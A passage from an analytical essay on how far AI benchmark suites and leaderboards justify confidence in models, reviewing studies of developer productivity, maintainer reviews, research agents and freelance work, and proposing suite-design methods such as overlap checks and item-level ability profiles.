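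*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) questions whether scientists generally suffer from such illusions. All scientific explanations are incomplete, and a scientist who treats them as provisional knows this. The same defence applies to dashboard readers who treat a suite as a partial record of a model's abilities and expect surprises, because they are under no illusion that their knowledge is complete.

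### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a language model answer one question change their expectations of how it will do on another. They call the pattern of these changes the human generalization function.

Participants in the online survey first read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name the model. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, which came from the 57 subjects in MMLU and 22 tasks in BBH. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

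Most randomly chosen pairs did not change anyone's estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy is unlikely to affect what people expect of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. On a final set of 492 pairs, given one that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time. So people generalise fairly consistently, although not always correctly.

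BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Dashboards show percentages and hide the individual mistakes, which people may learn the most from.

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how a better model can produce worse results. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but can do nothing else. A second model is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. The user correctly trusts the first model with arithmetic alone. But after seeing the second succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, the user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

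Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The first model gets all 100 of its questions right, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the second model's mistakes cancel out its successes, and the user would have done better with the weaker model.

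The stronger model loses its advantage only because of the user's mistaken belief. A user who knew about the gap would get 200 right answers and no wrong ones. A single mathematics score of 67% would hide the gap. In this case, a longer list with separate scores for the two kinds of calculus would reveal it and correct the user's false confidence.

More generally, if a right answer gains 1 and a wrong answer costs α, using the model is worthwhile only if:

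probability of a right answer > α / (1 + α)

Using a model is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above a threshold. That threshold is 50% when a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, and 99% when a mistake does 99 times as much harm. Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models, giving mistakes more weight at higher thresholds. A score of 1 would mean perfect expectations.

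| Certainty the user requires | Alpaca, a small model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

At 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models and Alpaca the lowest, but at 99% the order was reversed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence in what the models can do.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, the eight models' scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392. These scores are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the results table shows no error bars, so chance could explain the difference. Vafa and colleagues also calculated the scores using BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. Nobody in the survey gave real work to a model.

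More strikingly, people would be optimistic about every model. With a threshold of 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and roughly equals people's doubt that it will answer them correctly. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that, on average, people would give the model about a 61% or 62% chance of correctly answering a question it gets wrong.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. People also now have more experience of how models fail. Vafa and colleagues expected that people's generalisations might change over time and recommended repeating the survey. They showed participants only one answer at a time, so the study didn't test how people respond to a whole table of scores.

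How much a table of good scores should raise a reader's confidence in a model depends on whether the benchmarks are independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can process insurance claims. Suppose also that a good score on a benchmark is three times as likely if the model can do this as if it can't. One good score should then raise the reader's estimate to 75%. Five good scores from independent benchmarks should raise it to 99.6%, because the odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1. But if four of the benchmarks just repeat the first, the estimate should stay at 75%. A reader who wrongly treats them as independent will be 99.6% sure of something that has a 25% chance of being false.

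### Eight researchers and their leaderboards

The argument also assumes that people look at dashboards. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose language models. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards. One said they had never checked a ranking, and another had not known what the columns meant when they first saw a leaderboard.

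Seven of the eight researchers relied mainly on recommendations from peers to choose models. One estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their model use. Most also tried models themselves, and several stayed with one that was good enough instead of looking for the best.

A leaderboard could give false confidence to people who never look at it, through colleagues who do. If three colleagues recommend the same model because they all saw it at the top of one ranking, a researcher may treat this as three independent opinions. The researchers Sadeghi et al. interviewed also heard about models on social media, where people share scores. Sadeghi et al. did not trace where the recommendations came from, so the interviews can't show how often leaderboards influence people this way.

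Those who did use leaderboards tended to use them cautiously, to narrow the list of models before testing any. Seven of the eight knew that companies can tune models to do well on fixed benchmarks. All eight preferred leaderboards based on people's votes, partly because they found them easier to interpret. One person did not understand what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant.

Sadeghi and colleagues overstate how uniform the group was when they write that all eight researchers distrusted leaderboards but continued to use them as rough guides. In their own tally of the interviews, six researchers had this attitude and only three used leaderboards to filter models. Someone who had never checked a ranking could hardly have continued to use one. The interviewer also showed participants examples of leaderboards, so those who barely knew them may have formed their opinions during the interview.

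Eight people are also too few to show what computer scientists in general do. Even in a random sample, five out of eight would be consistent with anywhere from about 24% to 91% of the profession being unfamiliar with leaderboards. Sadeghi and colleagues instead recruited the eight through one Canadian university and personal contacts, and six were still students. Those who didn't know about leaderboards were mostly from fields outside language processing, so a different mix of fields would have changed the result.

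The interviews recorded what people said about their habits, but a ranking may still influence someone who claims to distrust it. The researchers also made no checkable predictions about models, so the study does not measure whether their confidence was justified.

### Journalists, buyers, investors and regulators

Organisations can act on scores that no one strongly believes. All three language-processing researchers told Sadeghi and colleagues that peer reviewers expect comparisons with the best-performing models. A researcher might therefore report a benchmark result to get a paper published while privately doubting that it means much. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy did not feel this pressure.

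The reports that exaggerated GPT-6 Astra's progress on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that journalists can misread scores, but they concerned a single benchmark. A larger suite would not have caused the mistake and might have helped correct it.

The evidence about buyers is less direct. Sadeghi and colleagues write that companies often rely on ranking platforms to choose a model, but they interviewed academic researchers. The experiment with novice investors shows that useless extra figures can affect trading, but professional investors may have analysts to help them ignore such figures.

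Regulators may also be legally required to give a yes-or-no answer. Under the EU's AI Act, a model either falls into the systemic-risk category or it doesn't, though the criteria include computing power and the number of users as well as benchmarks. Suppose a regulator set a threshold of 80 on some index, and a model scored 82 with a standard error of 3. Without other information, there would be about a 25% chance that the model's true score was below 80. A decision to put the model in the higher category wouldn't show that uncertainty, so people who rely on the decision may be more confident in it than the officials who made it.

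The claim that larger suites make readers overconfident is therefore still an extrapolation from other fields. The psychological evidence makes the claim plausible, especially when the extra scores agree with each other and add little information. But that evidence doesn't show how large the effect is for benchmarks, or whether experienced readers avoid it.

Sadeghi and colleagues call for studies of how seeing a leaderboard affects people's choice of model. An experiment on confidence would not need to be very large. If the gap between readers' confidence and accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 readers per group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in that gap between readers shown three scores and readers shown 30. Researchers would also need to vary how much the benchmarks overlap, because 30 scores from unrelated tests might improve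 accuracy enough to justify the extra confidence.

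## Whether suite scores predict performance outside the test

Suppose a model fixes 80% of the bugs in a benchmark, and a software company expects it to clear 80% of the company's bug backlog. Six months later, the backlog has shrunk by only 20%. The benchmark's tests don't check everything the job requires, so the company's engineers may have rejected many fixes that would have passed those tests. Alternatively, the fixes may have been fine, but nobody had time to review them. Or the company may have used an older, weaker model, in which case its experience shows little about the model that scored 80%.

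Each explanation implies something different about the score. If the tests left out part of the job, the score made the model look more useful than it was. If the engineers were the bottleneck, the score may have been accurate, and the company misjudged how much its output depended on writing fixes. If the model was out of date, the company's expectation may still come true with a newer one.

Researchers have made comparisons like this in software, AI research, laboratory biology and freelance work, and often more than one of the explanations applies.

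### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

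Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so they also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

On average, the five models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the problems, but their adjusted rate of acceptance by maintainers was about 32%, 24 points lower. The adjustment is uncertain because METR estimated it from only 47 fixes. If the true acceptance rate for human fixes were between 55% and 81%, the gap would be between 18 and 30 points.

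The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, but rejected others because they broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a fix as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

Gains in test scores also didn't match improvements in the models' code. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, compared with 51 for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 63, but METR found that its code was better written, which the tests don't measure. Some of these small differences may be due to chance.

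The benchmark left out part of what maintainers look for in a fix. Lack of time can't explain the gap, because METR paid the maintainers by the hour to review the fixes. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. Better elicitation might have removed many of the faults.

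### Research without a number to improve

Most tests of how well agents do AI research give them a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model after training. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no such number.

They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was meant for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

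They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented computers, but their judgment was much worse. The agent on the personas question planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether those ideas would work. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents also left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

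Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Agents that write acceptable papers half the time would still fail both times in a quarter of such tests. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The test also had no human comparison. A researcher given only six days might have failed too, since the original authors had worked on their papers for months.

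However, how the agents failed is more informative than the number of rejections. A benchmark that supplies the goal and the measure of success can't test whether an agent chooses good hypotheses or knows when it has enough evidence. Kirgis and colleagues ran the experiment in 2026 and saw similar failures when they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, so an old model probably isn't the cause. They plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 next.

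### When a person does part of the work

Benchmarks usually test a model on its own, but employers often want to know how much more their staff could do with it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR studied this. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025.

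Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

Both results can be right. A model that solves half of all problems can still slow people down, because it takes time to instruct the model and check its work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and getting and checking an AI answer takes 40 minutes. If half the answers are usable and the person does the task by hand when they aren't, the average is 40 minutes plus half of an hour, or 70 minutes, 17% longer than working by hand. If 80% are usable, the average falls to 52 minutes, which saves 8 minutes per task.

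The developers in the trial knew their projects very well, and the projects had high standards for code. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may help in many other settings. Beginners, for example, would be slower without AI and so might gain more from it, but they might also be worse at checking its output.

Models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 people to use the internet, either alone or with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure for producing a virus.

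Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial can't show whether models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to models could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

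Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the interval around that estimate includes no effect.

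All three explanations may have contributed to this gap. Written tests leave out manual skills, and participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants also limited how much the models could help, because they may not have known what to ask or recognised a wrong answer. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two of the eight weeks.

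The trial also shows that direct experience can change beliefs about AI. Over the weeks, people who had models became less convinced that the models helped them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

### More code, but few more releases

Even if AI makes a programmer much faster, other people may still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all three, output rose as follows:

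| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Nobody assigned the AI tools at random, so some developers may have adopted them just as they were about to do more work anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same analysis on tools that don't use AI.

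They explain the pattern with an economic model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the paper's estimate of how poorly extra code replaces human effort, the output of the next stage rises by this factor:

gain = (θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the next stage. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, multiplying the code by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so a model that writes code even faster makes almost no difference once reviewers are the bottleneck.

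A release can contain one small fix or a year of new features, so counting releases may understate the benefit. The data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use. But app stores show a similar pattern. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four stores studied. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users need more time to find the good ones.

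A high score on a coding benchmark can therefore be good evidence that a model writes working code but a poor guide to how much software a company will release. An MIT Sloan article about the research quotes a professor who hears of developers doing a day's work in minutes. Such reports can be true even if releases rise by only 30%.

### Results that have gone out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that among ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

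These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 4% on the other seven. The average saving is about 21%, but if the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 4%. METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than the first trial's results showed, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

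The 19% slowdown was measured among experienced developers using AI tools from early 2025. It is still good evidence that impressive benchmark scores don't guarantee faster work, but it doesn't measure the effect of today's AI, because several generations of newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

More recent estimates of the benefit are much higher but less rigorous. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He infers that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. His estimate depends heavily on that assumption about the value of each line, and Demirer and colleagues found that the amount of code can rise far more than anything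 people do with it.

Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. It used AI models to estimate those hours, so this evidence is also indirect.

Results on paid freelance work have changed even faster. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a benchmark of real freelance projects, and the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, an average of about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

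By July 2026, the best result had risen from 2.5% (six projects) to 16.1% (about 39), according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newer models also had better scaffolds, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes, so part of the gain may come from the scaffolds rather than the models.

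In October 2025, someone could reasonably have cited the 2.5% as proof that high scores on knowledge tests meant little for paid work. By July 2026, relying on that figure would have understated what agents could do by a factor of six. But the best agent still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. The headline figure gives no credit for those projects, though some may have been nearly good enough, and a client with an hour for corrections might have found them useful.

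GDPval and APEX-Agents also use tasks with economic value. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three benchmarks rise. But they warn that the tasks are clearly defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find clients and work out what they want, and a test that supplies a finished brief doesn't measure either skill.

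### What the forecasters expected

The last premise of the case against suites is that people's beliefs about models are wrong more often than their confidence suggests. Three of these studies recorded forecasts that can help test this premise.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How will AI change developers' completion times? | 24% shorter (the developers), 38% shorter (machine-learning experts), 39% shorter (economists) | 19% longer |
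| How many novices with models will complete the core laboratory tasks? | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| How many novices without models will complete them? | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| Will an agent's research paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | 30% chance | Neither paper did |
| Will the research agent get stuck in errors it can't resolve? | Nine of 11 respondents expected so | Only one fault needed a human repair |

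The forecasts for software were clearly wrong. Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had cut their times by 20%, so using a model at work doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken belief about it.

Forecasters overestimated the biology success rates for both groups, so they underestimated how hard the tasks were even for people without models. They expected models to raise the success rate from 12.0% to 27.0%, a factor of 2.25. An effect that large is compatible with the trial's result, because its interval extends to 2.62.

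The forecasters did reasonably well on the research papers. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, both would be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). But most of the forecasters were too pessimistic about the engineering.

Only the 30% forecast is a probability. The others show how far people's best guesses were from the results, but not how confident people were in those guesses, so they are only partial evidence of false confidence. The forecasters also drew on information other than benchmarks, such as their own use of AI, so their errors can't all be attributed to suites.

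The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, concluded from recent benchmark results in 2026 that the median expert is probably underestimating AI progress substantially. This is good evidence that scores have risen faster than experts expected, but not that models' usefulness outside the tests has grown as much. People could well underestimate how fast models improve and still overestimate how much this speeds up their work.

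### Why rankings travel better than scores

Benchmark scores can rank models correctly even when they poorly predict how well those models perform at work. METR says its findings are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

The machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt goes further, arguing in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings are the main thing benchmarks contribute to science. Image-recognition researchers relied for years on rankings carrying over from one benchmark to another. They tried out new designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, because it took little compute, then built larger versions of the most promising ones for ImageNet. This would have wasted a lot of effort if the best designs on CIFAR-10 had not usually been among the best on ImageNet.

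Those researchers all trained their models on the same pictures, so differences in the results reflected the models' designs and not their training data. Users of language models don't have that advantage, because the models learn from different and often secret data. Hardt compares the problem to an exam in which a weaker student does better by preparing more. He also argues that a suite with more varied tasks is necessarily more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as the addition of a weak model. Adding different kinds of benchmarks can therefore give a fuller picture of each model but make the overall ranking less stable.

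The workplace evidence on rankings is limited but encouraging when models are far apart. On the Remote Labor Index, all three newer models did better than every model tested before them. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is less than one standard error, so their order could easily change with another set of projects. Demirer and colleagues also found larger effects with each generation of coding tools, and the effects changed around the time of major model releases, which suggests that higher scores are related to usefulness.

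Rankings are less dependable when scores are close. In METR's study of maintainers, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality. A company that cares about readable code could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4 despite its slightly lower score.

Most of the studies test predictions about what people or organisations will achieve with AI, so they provide little evidence about which model is best. They are strong evidence against reading a benchmark percentage as the share of a job that a model can do, or as the time it will save. The maintainers' reviews and the freelance projects also test claims about how capable a model is, because they compare its work with a professional standard. In both, models did much worse than their best automatic scores would suggest. A suite would still be useful for choosing which models to try, provided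 that the leading ones are clearly ahead and the final choice depends on a trial with the actual work.

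## Suite designs that support better-founded confidence

An insurer choosing a model to process claims can't run a six-month trial of every model, so it has to narrow the choice using other people's tests. Evaluators can make those tests a better guide by changing how they choose benchmarks, what they calculate from the results and what they publish. Every change has a drawback, and the evidence for some is limited.

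### Starting from a claim

An evaluator can start by writing down a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "this model extracts the right policy number, date and amount from at least 95% of typed claim forms". The claim determines which documents to collect and what counts as success, and it helps determine how many documents are needed. If a model gets 96% of 200 forms right, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so its true rate could easily be below 95%. With 2,000 forms, the standard error is 0.44 points, and a score of 96% would be 2.3 standard errors above the claimed 95%.

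Deciding what to claim before choosing the tests makes it harder to present a narrow result as a broad one, or to report only the tests a model did well on. However, existing benchmarks seldom match the claim, so somebody has to pay for new test items.

Bean and colleagues turned their review of 445 benchmark papers into a checklist with eight parts. They worked through it for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

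| Part of the checklist | What the evaluator does | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | States what the benchmark covers and scores separate skills separately | Clear definition, but no separate scores for reading and reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Checks whether the answer format or other skills affect the score | Slips in arithmetic can spoil sound reasoning |
| Choose representative items | Samples from a defined range of tasks and includes reworded versions | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
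| Account for reused data | Reports the old data's flaws and compares old and new results | All the problems were new |
| Prepare for leaks | Keeps some items private and tests for memorised answers | No private items |
| Use statistics | Reports the number of items and the uncertainty | Several runs, with the spread between them |
| Analyse errors | Sorts wrong answers by cause | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark | Explains why the tasks and metric support the claim | Explains the advance on older problem sets, but not the link to reasoning in general |

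Some of these checks take little effort. Suppose a model solves 85% of the problems but puts one answer in ten in the wrong format, whether or not the answer is right. It will score 76.5%. Letting the model retry after a formatting error, as Bean and colleagues suggest, should recover most of the missing 8.5 points.

There is less evidence for the checklist as a whole than for its parts. Bean and colleagues derived it from the faults they found and didn't test whether benchmarks that follow it predict anything better. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and ask researchers to publish the completed list with a reason for each omission. A ticked box shows only that somebody did a check, and the benchmark may have done badly on it.

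### Removing overlap and varying the tasks

A publisher can check a suite for overlap with the four-step workflow that Sha and Zhao recommend:

1. Calculate how closely each pair of benchmarks agrees on the ranking of models, and flag pairs with a correlation above 0.9.
2. Calculate the effective dimensionality (ED) of the whole suite, which estimates how many independent differences between models it captures. If the ED is below 2, look for a different kind of benchmark to add.
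3. Repeat the calculation every three months as new models arrive.
4. Before adding a benchmark, check that its correlation with each existing one is below 0.7.

A publisher can reduce double counting by checking how closely benchmark scores correlate, which takes only a table of scores and a few lines of code. On the second Open LLM Leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.96 but each received a sixth of the weight, so what they jointly measured made up a third of the average. The publisher could drop one of them or have them share a single weight, with 10% for each and 20% for each of the other four benchmarks. If they shared a weight, somebody would still have to run both, but the publisher would notice if a model's BBH score pulled away from its MMLU-Pro score.

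The evidence shows that these choices can change the ranking, but not that the pruned suite is better. When Sha and Zhao dropped MMLU-Pro, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but a different one came first. They also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduced the original ranking. The best set included both BBH and MMLU-Pro, which is unsurprising because the original ranking counted twice what the two have in common. To learn which ranking is more accurate, an evaluator has to compare both with results from outside the suite.

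The thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7 are rules of thumb, and the correlations depend on which models are in the table. Ideally the publisher would use only the models that readers are choosing between, but there may be too few for a reliable estimate. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Varying the subject of the tasks may not reduce the overlap. In BigCodeBench, the set of practical programming tasks, drawing on seven software libraries instead of one made almost no difference to the ED. Sha and Zhao found that shared libraries, differences in difficulty and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation in how closely models' results on pairs of tasks matched. They attribute the rest to the logical structure of the tasks, although chance must account for some of it.

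SWE-bench tasks, by contrast, all follow the same routine of reading a bug report, finding the code, editing it and running tests. Only 57% of task pairs were weakly correlated (between −0.3 and 0.3), compared with 93% in BigCodeBench. Someone designing insurance tests could therefore vary the kind of work as well as the kind of policy. One task might be to copy a figure, another to notice that a document is missing, and a third to reconcile two accounts of an accident. A trial with a few dozen models would show whether the tasks separate the models in different ways.

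Designers should be careful about making a high ED the goal. Sha and Zhao wrote a program that builds a test by repeatedly adding the task that raises the ED most. The 50 BigCodeBench tasks it chose had an ED of 37.8. But purely random results would give almost the same figure, according to the formula the paper uses for T tasks and N models:

ED of random results = TN / (T + N) = (50 × 153) / (50 + 153) = 37.7

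A program that maximises ED will tend to favour tasks on which models succeed or fail haphazardly, because those look like new dimensions. The 50 tasks did carry some signal, since they ranked about 92% of model pairs in the same order as the full benchmark. But the advantage over random tasks was small on new models. On SWE-bench, 100 tasks chosen using the weaker 60% of models ranked 90.5% of pairs of stronger models correctly, compared with 88.5% for random tasks.

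### Predicting results item by item

The ADeLe Team points out that relying on an average score means assuming that the test resembles the work the model will do. When the work is different, a user needs to know which tasks the model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two record how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the task makes no such demand, to 5 or more.

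Zhou and colleagues give the example of a logic question with four premises: every A is a B, every D is an E, some Bs are Cs, and no C is a D. The model has to say what follows about A and E, and the correct answer is that nothing does. They suggest that this question might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. In another example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. That question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

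To profile a model, the evaluator runs it on 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and plots its success rate against the level of each demand. The plot for each demand includes only items on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding harder questions to the test would lower the model's average score but should leave its ability much the same. The ability figure also doesn't depend on which other models are tested, unlike the factors in a factor analysis.

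Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in logical reasoning and 5 in understanding other minds, and that no other demand gets in the way. If success follows an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1.5, its chance of success is:

logic question: 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (3 − 4))) = 18%

marble question: 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (5 − 4))) = 82%

An average over the two kinds of question would be 50%, which would be a poor guide to either.

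Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models to predict which items the model would solve. Each program used the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing would score 0.5.

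| What was new to the program | Average AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Using a model's average score as the prediction for every item gives an AUROC of 0.5, because all items get the same predicted chance of success. A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the text of the questions was a stronger baseline. It performed as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, where its AUROC was 0.79.

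This is good evidence that the demands help predict results on unfamiliar text questions. It's weaker evidence about office work, because all the tasks came from published benchmarks and few involved acting as an agent. There were also too few very hard items to find the limits of the best models, and predictions for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks.

The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since overtaken. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the published version, says that GPT-5 did better than standard models at logic and mathematics, but not how well the method predicted GPT-5's results. It claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is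 suspiciously close to GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks in the 2025 paper, and AUROC doesn't measure the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so predicting success every time would have been 71% accurate.

The profiles can also show why benchmarks with the same label give different results. Microsoft reports that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one. A reader who sees only one of those scores could confidently misjudge how well the model reasons.

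Rating the items takes the most work. GPT-4o made 289,944 ratings, which evaluators can reuse for every new model. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But if GPT-4o misjudges one kind of demand, the mistake affects the profile of every model. Other researchers have started to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for instance, uses them to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers.

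### Ranking models by how predictable they are

A less accurate model can be more useful if people can predict when it will fail. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 tasks right, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Model B gets 60 right, but a program picks out 60 tasks in advance and B solves 57 of them. A company that can tolerate a 10% error rate on the tasks it hands over can give those 60 to B, but it can't give any to A.

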